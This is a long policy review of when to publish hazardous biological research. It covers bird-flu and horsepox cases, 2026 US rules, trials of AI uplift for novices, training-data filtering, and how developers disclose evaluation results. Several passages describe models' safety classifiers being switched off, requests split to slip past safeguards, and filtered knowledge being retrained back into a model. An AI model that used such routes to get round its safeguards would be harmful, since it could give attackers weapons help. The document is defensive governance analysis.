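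Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked NSABB for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the board voted unanimously in December that the journals should leave out the information others would need to repeat the experiments. The board did not think the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds justified the risk of a deliberate attack. It worried less, at least at first, that another laboratory might copy the work and have an accident.

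The board wanted the details to be available to health officials and researchers who had a good reason to see them. But someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country with an interest in bird flu, then send them the details securely. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to do it.

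Opposition grew. After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the US government asked NSABB to look again. On 29 and 30 March the board recommended, again unanimously, publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific revision.

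NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The majority also saw more use for the results than before, since health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses and might choose better strains for vaccine stockpiles. Foreign governments might stop sharing information about outbreaks if the United States seemed to withhold results that could protect their people.

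The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They thought the altered viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain and the paper would soon help someone misuse the research. They doubted the benefits because viruses in nature may not evolve as they did in the laboratory, and officials watching for the changes seen in the laboratory might miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

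The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

We can't tell from the votes how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from the lack of any way to share a redacted paper. If Berns was right, the board might have kept to redaction had someone been ready to manage it. Both the majority and the minority saw a critical need for a system to give vetted people access to sensitive results. Although the majority approved publication, it wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties.

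### Botulinum: a secret that got in the way of checking it

Two years later, without anyone asking them to, researchers withheld the gene sequence of what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. They had found the toxin in a case of infant botulism, and standard antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. They described it in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but asked permission to keep the sequence out of public databases, where authors normally deposit it. The journal agreed because no antitoxin existed yet.

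The lack of an antitoxin was also a reason to publish the sequence. It made the sequence more dangerous in the wrong hands, but it also made it more urgent for other laboratories to work on an antitoxin, and few could do so without the sequence. After the finders shared samples of the bacterium, other laboratories found that the gene resembled parts of two known types and that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. The original alarm was therefore exaggerated, but it had some basis, since *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* notes that the antitoxins worked far less efficiently than against the known types.

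Withholding the sequence mainly delayed an accurate estimate of the danger. The original papers are dated 2014 and the reassessment 2016. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because outsiders needed the bacterium itself, not just its sequence, to test the antitoxins. Health officials may have worried about an untreatable toxin in the meantime. In a commentary on the later results, the microbiologist Paul Keim argued that researchers have a duty to let others work on countermeasures, and that holding back rivals for personal, professional or commercial reasons is unethical.

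A few laboratories with samples were enough to correct the mistake, so the case does not show that the finders should have published everything. The arrangement lacked a quick way for those laboratories to get the samples and the sequence.

### Horsepox: review after the experiment

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a team led from the University of Alberta that had rebuilt horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is thought to be extinct in nature and is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed 30 per cent of those it infected before vaccination eradicated it. Critics wondered why the paper had been published, according to a news headline in *Science*.

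The researchers defended the synthesis as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine, since the older vaccines can have serious side effects. They also argued that specialists already knew it was possible, and that governments would prepare for it only once somebody had done it. The journal's dual-use research committee concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

Critics replied that smallpox vaccines already existed, including a newer and safer one, and that there was little demand for another. They thought the paper offered a small benefit and made it easier to recreate smallpox, which most people born since the 1970s have not been vaccinated against. They also objected that a few scientists, a company and a journal had made a decision that could affect everybody.

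News of the horsepox synthesis came out in 2017, before the journal's committee met, so the committee could not have kept the main fact secret. It could still have asked the authors to cut their description of the method. Lewis and colleagues mention horsepox as perhaps the latest sign that existing arrangements sometimes fail, and want researchers to make such decisions before the work starts.

### Matching the disclosure to the danger

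Lewis and colleagues draw three principles from cases like these: predict which projects will produce hazardous information, work out how much it would help good and bad actors, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

The second principle is to imagine the worst plausible outcome. For the botulinum toxin, this was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because even states have struggled to spread toxins widely. Lewis and colleagues therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. They are more cautious about a 2001 case in which Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. If someone could do the same to smallpox, the result might threaten civilisation.

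The Australian government thought publishing the mousepox result was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same discovery without warning in a more dangerous virus. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine might not be enough. Others thought it could only help an attacker. Lewis and colleagues think a warning has to be very valuable to justify publishing a result whose worst case is so terrible.

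Biologists in the bird flu dispute consider the threat from the wild virus as well as from people who might misuse the research. Publishing more detail might help someone who wanted to start a pandemic, but publishing less might leave health officials not knowing what to look for in the wild virus, so no amount of detail reduces both risks.

The third principle leaves several options between printing everything and printing nothing:

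- check the identity of people who want the sensitive part
- describe the result without pointing out how someone could misuse it
- write in technical language that specialists follow easily and others do not
- leave out the practical know-how that papers seldom include anyway

Only the first of these keeps specific information from specific people. The others rely on readers failing to notice or understand something, and Lewis and colleagues expected them to weaken as science became more accessible. That has happened quickly, since anyone can now ask an AI model to explain a technical paper. Leaving out know-how helps only if attackers can't succeed with written instructions alone.

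### Scoring an invented project

Research managers still have to apply general principles to each paper. Atanda and colleagues wrote a framework for RAND that uses forms and scores to guide that decision. A lead researcher spends up to half an hour on the first form before the project is approved, and about an hour on a longer one within eight weeks of the start. The team fills in both again before publishing, in case the work has produced an unforeseen hazard.

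Suppose a team wants to measure how often a country's ports catch a wheat disease in imported grain. Farmers and officials would benefit from knowing that inspections are poor. But a list of the ports that miss the disease most often could help somebody bring in infected grain on purpose.

1. On the first form, the team describes this hazard, who might exploit it, and who would benefit from the results. The managers approve the project.
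2. Some weeks later, the team answers four questions about how likely misuse is, from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). It answers 3, 4, 2 and 3, for an average of 3, or roughly even odds.
3. It answers four more about the consequences and how well the authorities could handle them, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It answers 2, 3, 1 and 2, for an average of 2.
4. The managers find the square for 3 and 2 on a five-by-five grid. It belongs to the intermediate-risk group, for which the framework advises publishing without the methods or the sensitive data.

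The team would publish the national detection rate and its advice on improving inspections, but leave out the figures for each port and the testing method. In the high-risk group, only people such as the port authorities would see the results.

The forms make people consider the same questions every time and leave a record that others can challenge. The numbers are less precise than they look. Answers of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also average 2, although one of them describes a catastrophe. Atanda and colleagues warn of a related problem with very unlikely disasters. A 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance get the same score, but if the disaster would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 100 in one case and 10,000 in the other. They advise calculating such cases directly and treat the grid as only one of the things managers should consider.

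RAND designed the framework for its own studies, so a laboratory would have to adapt it. It also depends on self-regulation. Managers can call in outside experts but keep the final decision, and the researchers who supply the scores usually want to publish.

### When biology does have a patch

Some defences against biological attack are software, and the practices of security researchers apply to them. For example, in the Microsoft study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to patch DNA-order screening programs after thousands of AI-designed toxin variants had got past them.

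The team could coordinate this disclosure because the weakness was in a program that its makers could change, an option the bird flu researchers did not have. The team also had the nonprofit IBBIS vet requests for the sensitive data, which solved the problem that NSABB could not solve in 2012.

The arrangement could still repeat part of the botulinum problem. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS contributed to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, so anyone who wants to check the study must apply to an organisation that took part in it. That involvement also means IBBIS knows the material well. Its expert committee offers some protection against favouritism, but approved applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement that could limit what critics can publish.

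Better screening protects people only when companies use it. In 2026 the US government adopted a screening policy for federally funded science, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy doesn't cover other customers and urges Congress to close the gap. Until then, a privately funded buyer may be able to look for a supplier that screens less carefully.

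#### Restricting data by level

Recent proposals would apply tiered access to whole classes of data and tools as well as to single papers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses two of them. "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy article in *Science*, proposes restricting some biological data by level. Carter and Butchello's framework bases access to an AI tool on how risky the tool is.

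Controls on data act earlier than controls on tools, because a developer cannot train a model on data it cannot get. They may also be harder to get around. Users might remove the safeguards from a finished model, but a model trained without the dangerous data contains less dangerous information in the first place. The drawback is that a level covers everything in a category, including data that would mostly help people develop treatments. Nobody can recall data that are already public, so the levels would work best for results that researchers haven't produced yet.

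Under both proposals, someone has to decide which level each dataset or tool belongs in. That takes the same judgements about likelihood and consequences as RAND's grid, but a mistake would affect every researcher who uses the data, not just one paper's authors.

### What US rules now require

American policy has moved the main decision from journals to funders. The rules that followed the bird flu dispute would have flagged both experiments when they were proposed. Policy on publication has also become more cautious. In 2013 the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected the researchers to share their results broadly. By 2017 White House guidance called for results to be "responsibly communicated". Epstein reads this as recognition that broad sharing can sometimes make misuse more likely.

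The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, sets out the current U.S. rules and replaces four earlier policies. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. An information hazard can count as such a harm, so a project may fall under the ban because of what others could learn from it.

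Projects that might cross the line can still get money, after these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could produce a prohibited result.
2. If it could, the researcher and a review panel at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work within the rules. The plan may include warning journals before submitting a paper.
3. A single national board, independent of the researchers, reviews the project, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
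4. The institution's panel checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The rules don't bind journals, but the government suggests that journals set up procedures for risky papers and consider reviewing those papers more strictly than usual.

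The policy has large gaps. It bans purely computational work only when a country, institution or person on a US list of concern takes part, so other teams could still use AI to design a dangerous protein if they did not plan to make it. The government encourages institutions with no federal money for the life sciences to follow the rules but does not require them to. Institutions that receive such money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the ban covers only federal funding.

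Scientists disagree about whether the rules are too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the categories are so broad that enforcing them would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such research, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". A vague rule with a five-year penalty may lead cautious researchers to avoid useful work that the government never meant to ban.

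Earlier rules seem to have had the opposite fault of letting too much research escape review. Between 2017 and 2024, the health department reviewed only four proposals under its policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Epstein writes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review. The new policy lets the national board audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that their projects raise no concern. These audits should help to show which explanation is right.

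The government gave its agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their review panels. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous projects stays in force until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

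## Do written instructions give an attacker what was missing?

Cutting the method out of a paper protects people only if attackers lack the method and can't easily get it elsewhere. Some scholars of weapons programmes think attackers more often lack skill, materials or a competent organisation. If they are right, redacting a paper mostly hinders other researchers. Since 2024, several groups have studied the question by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do on biology tasks.

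### What instructions leave out

A beginner cannot learn to ride a bicycle from an accurate description alone. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi argued in the 1960s that scientists depend on know-how they pick up through practice and tradition.

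*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes between different kinds of tacit knowledge: muscle memory, expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, and knowledge spread across a team. Only muscle memory can't be passed on through publication. Expert judgement stops being tacit as soon as an expert explains it in a troubleshooting guide or in answer to a stranger's question on a forum.

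In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even governments needed more than written procedures and materials to make biological weapons. Soviet scientists who moved production of a weapon to a new site needed years and help from colleagues who had made it before.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a private group that tried to make biological weapons and failed. It had plenty of money, its own premises and members with science degrees, and it spent several years on the effort in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons hurt nobody, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

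Aum could read the same journals as everyone else, so a lack of published information was probably not its main problem. Its biological programme went wrong in several ways at once. A patient expert adviser might have caught some of the mistakes, but nobody can tell how far the programme would then have got.

In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND used another case to argue that tacit knowledge is an unreliable barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they describe how the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training, built a bomb using information from the internet and solved unexpected problems as he worked. They consider that work more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. But one success does not show how many people failed with the same information, and complicated chemistry may need different skills from work with living cells.

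Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, think that people overrate the barrier because they lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn to measure small volumes of liquid in days with supervision or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills. The estimates come from the experience of seven scientists, and the trials below support them only in part.

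### A bomb designed from the library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. The laboratory gave the job to a few physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no special knowledge of weapons. They could use only unclassified publications. When they wanted to test an idea, they described an experiment, and weapons experts told them what result it would have given.

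They had a credible design in under three years. They chose the harder of the two basic approaches because the easier one seemed unlikely to impress anyone.

The experiment showed that keeping the design secret would not stop a few well-trained people for long. It did not show that they could have built the bomb. They never had to obtain the nuclear material, which is the hardest part for most countries, or to shape it and assemble a device. They were also physicists with doctorates, and they got free, quick and correct answers to their imaginary experiments. A real programme would have had to run those experiments and work out why some of them failed.

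The success of the Nth Country Experiment is compatible with the failure of Aum's biological programme, because the experiment required only a design on paper, while Aum failed at the practical work. The AI trials have found a similar difference between written and practical tasks.

### What happened when novices got AI models

The best-known early trials are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary attack did no better with the chatbots of the time than with the internet alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, but either gain could have been due to chance.

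Models soon improved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do anything.

#### Written problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants with access to several leading models from mid-2025 answered more than 17 per cent correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for people who had only the internet. The percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "4.16× more accurate", which is a ratio of odds.

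On three of the four sets of problems with expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Only ten people without a science background did the multiple-choice and short written problems, taking turns with and without AI.

#### The laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

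Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They were measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. Participants were told what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

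Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three central tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to detect a difference reliably when so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

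Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

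The cell-growing result partly supports Jia and colleagues. Experts had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it using only the internet. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder than anyone had expected.

#### Newer models and better-trained people

Later tests used stronger models but mostly assessed written plans. In April 2026, Anthropic reported trials in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A missing piece of information may matter more to these experts because they already have many of the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

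The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported the largest effects on laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, and AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding is harder for outsiders to assess than the trial by Hong and colleagues, who published success rates for both groups.

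Small trials add little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift. The other's results favoured AI, but it had too few participants to be conclusive. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, described a planning trial with 20 novices. Those using Beam averaged 0.4 points and those using another model, Kimi K3, averaged 6.6, but one extreme score distorted the comparison. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial that compares two AI models can't show how much more either helps than the internet alone. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

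| Study | AI models | Participants | Task | With internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 57 novices | Written and coding problems | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Written plans | Score of 0.37 | Score of 0.64 |

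### Why the bench results look so different

Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. Suppose beginners are trying to make a playable violin. One in five finds a sound plan, and one in twenty of those can carry it out, so 1 per cent succeed. If an AI model raises the share with a sound plan to four in five, the success rate quadruples, but only to 4 per cent. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about one violin without AI and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

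An increase from 1 to 4 per cent could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying, so a bench trial that finds no significant effect is less reassuring than it sounds. However, according to Hong and colleagues' combined estimate, the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to produce a fourfold gain on a typical task.

The models also gave bad advice, and beginners could not recognise it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. It looks at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand. This choice needs no manual skill.

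Of the 56 people in the AI group originally recorded as having chosen the right materials, only 12 finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56), which suggests that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The people who planned well may have been more careful workers, though, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan.

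This makes the trial a poor guide to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could find a larger effect even if the participants' manual skills were no better.

Some of the gap would probably remain. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became somewhat less confident in its help, while the people without it became more certain that they were missing something.

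Expert judgement is also still hard for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories up to a point of decision and asked what to do next. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which came from the laboratories' actual decisions. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. An expert's passing remark in a paper could serve as such a hint.

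Machines may eventually do more of the hands-on work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations used DNA and RNA but no living cells. AutoDNA shows that the person who wants an experiment need not know how to do it, though it does not show that a novice could do dangerous work.

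### "It is already online"

A document can help an attacker even if every fact in it is already public, because the attacker would otherwise have to work out which facts matter, find them among outdated and mistaken ones, and fit them together. People who want to publish often reply that an attacker could already find the same facts, which can be misleading because it leaves out this work.

The trials give a rough measure of that difficulty. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all participants had internet access, and those with nothing else answered about 5 per cent of the problems correctly. The material they needed may well have been public, but they did not find it or could not use it.

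AI did not clearly help on one set of problems, for which all participants received the main published paper on the subject at the start. Those without AI scored 58 per cent and those with it scored 53, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, a single well-chosen document helped novices roughly as much as AI did on the other problems. The evidence is not strong, because the instructions to participants were accidentally missing a required section and the AI models sometimes refused to help.

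A review that collects scattered findings can be more dangerous than any of the papers it cites. But AI models can now do much of the collecting and answer questions about the result. This makes the review less useful to an attacker who has such a model, while a fact that appears nowhere else may become more useful, because the model can supply the surrounding information. The argument that information is already online therefore supports repeating a well-known fact more than publishing a missing one.

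Company safeguards made little difference in the study, where nearly 90 per cent of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The models may not help as readily with an openly malicious request as they did with the test problems, but a person with bad intentions can split the request into smaller questions.

AI can also fill in what an author has left out, as outsiders did with Google's quantum circuits. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological software from partial public information. AISI warns that if they can, withholding a tool's code or data may protect very little. Many developers do not withhold anything. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), which summarises that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3 per cent of 375 biological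 AI tools have any safeguards.

### Keeping published detail out of AI models

A paper posted today may end up in the training data for the next model. The model's users could then get the paper's contents without knowing the paper exists. Developers can try to prevent this by removing dangerous documents before training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, tested this in public. The team removed material related to biological threats from the training text and trained several fairly small models from scratch on the rest. The models knew much less about the filtered subjects but did just as well on others.

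The team then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models, as someone who downloads a model might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. Ordinary safeguards, which developers add after training, were more than ten times easier to undo. But filtering limits only what a model remembers. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that it received in a question or found through a search tool, so the original document still matters if the model can look it up.

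Companies had already begun to use such filters. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its downloadable model, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that took part in *Deep Ignorance*, complains that companies disclose almost nothing about how they filter data. In the same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which its filter reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by only about a third.

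Filtering a model's training data seems to work less well when the missing data are easy to obtain. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Later in 2025 other researchers retrained it on public sequences from human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability.

Filtering also requires somebody to recognise a document as dangerous. A developer can exclude a widely debated paper but may miss a remark in an unrelated one that would help an attacker. Other developers can still train on text that one company filters out, so an author who publishes a method expecting AI companies to filter it is relying on all of them to do so.

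### What one more detail adds

The harm a published detail does depends on what other obstacles an attacker faces. Suppose a paragraph raises the chance of getting one step right from 20 to 80 per cent. If only one would-be attacker in a thousand could manage all the other steps, the paragraph raises the overall chance of success by 0.06 percentage points. If one in ten could, the same paragraph raises it by 6 points, which makes it a hundred times as dangerous.

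One more general paper on the subject would probably have changed little for most novices who wanted to build a virus in 2025. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94 per cent of participants failed even though they were given a working laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would also have had to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention.

Written instructions could make more difference to a trained biologist who lacks one piece of the method. The passage that most helps such an attacker may be a practical tip, such as a note on why earlier attempts failed, rather than the headline result. Biologists who cut only the most alarming data before publishing might leave that note in. They could often remove it without much harm to other readers, unless those readers need it to repeat the work.

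The other barriers also change after publication. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had stopped making some serious mistakes within about a year, while published details remain public. Writers therefore have to consider what readers will be able to do with a detail in several years, which nobody can predict well. This uncertainty also weakens the case for withholding the detail, since a later model may derive it independently.

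The reassuring laboratory evidence does not apply when people can follow the instructions without special skill. Attackers can run a finished exploit as soon as they have it, and research on suicide reporting has found harm from published details that readers need only imitate. The tamper-evident medicine cap is another such case.

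## What do AI developers and evaluators leave out of their reports?

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, so they are usually the first to learn what a new model could help an attacker do. How much they should disclose became a public argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, training data and training code because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam.

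Some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and others called it bad science because nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the results or study the full model's faults. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had already trained and released a model of the same size.

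The lack of misuse may mean that the danger was small, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it got the field talking about publication. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, organised discussions and later published recommendations. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to describe the possible harms of their work.

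Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, because the model had already found serious flaws in widely used programs. The delay was more useful too, since maintainers could write patches in the meantime, whereas newspapers and their readers had no similar defence against fake articles. But as with GPT-2, outsiders had to trust much of the developer's account.

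### What an evaluation can give away

Testing a model for dangerous abilities creates a dilemma about what to publish, even if the developer never releases the model. The overall result warns officials and the public. But the test questions show which problems the testers think an attacker would face, and the model's best answers may be usable instructions. A full account of the method may also show readers how to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities. If the testers leave all of this out, readers get only a score and cannot tell whether the test was hard or the testers were competent.

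The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides an evaluation into parts that anyone may read, parts for "trusted networks" such as government agencies, known researchers and other AI developers, and parts for the few people who have to deal with the danger. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there, which reverses the usual presumption of openness in science.

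Suppose a company tests whether its new model would help beginners spread a crop disease. Sixty students answer questions, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. The testers also find a way around the model's safeguards. Under the Forum's scheme, the company would divide its report like this:

| Part of the report | Audience | Could the results change this? |
|---|---|---|
| The question: does the model help beginners with plant diseases? | Public | No |
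| The students' background and training | Public | No |
| The model's name | Public | Yes |
| A harmless sample question | Public | Yes |
| Average scores of 45 per cent with the model and 30 without | Public | Yes |
| A warning that the trial was small | Public | No |
| A complete scenario for an attack on a country's wheat | Trusted networks | Yes |
| The full design of the trial | Trusted networks | No |
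| A breakdown of the tasks on which the model helped most | Trusted networks | Yes |
| The extra tools that testers gave the model to improve its answers | Trusted networks | Yes |
| The way around the safeguards | Private | Yes |
| The unpublished test questions | Private | No |
| The data that made the model better at biology | Private | No |

The public can see from the average scores that the model helps, but an attacker could also learn from the breakdown what to use it for. The company could share the way around the safeguards more widely once it had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months, which is much longer than the 90 days software vendors usually get before a flaw is disclosed.

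Experts disagreed about whether to publish details of the extra tools used in testing. A model may score badly only because the testers didn't get the best out of it, so readers need to know how hard they tried. Some experts wanted to publish the details for that reason, while others feared this would help people misuse the model. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent and the general approach, and sharing the rest only within trusted networks.

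The brief is less clear about whether to name a model that the testers exploited. At one point it recommends naming any model already on public sale, partly so that outside experts can help fix it. Later it recommends against publishing the name if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk, so the company in the example could find support for either choice.

The rules also depend on what the company concludes. Some of the experts wanted more openness when a developer says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need evidence to check that claim, and this evidence is less likely to help an attacker. If the model is found to be dangerous, the company may publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for each evaluation, but it means the public learns the least about the most dangerous models. Readers who notice that a company has suddenly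 become vague may also guess why, as Soviet physicists reportedly did when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

### What researchers release

The Forum's tiers are advice for companies testing models in biology, but academics who build AI systems for breaking into computers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced an AI agent that attacks computer systems with little or no human help. Companies pay people to attack their systems to test their defences, but a criminal could use the same agent to attack a stranger's network.

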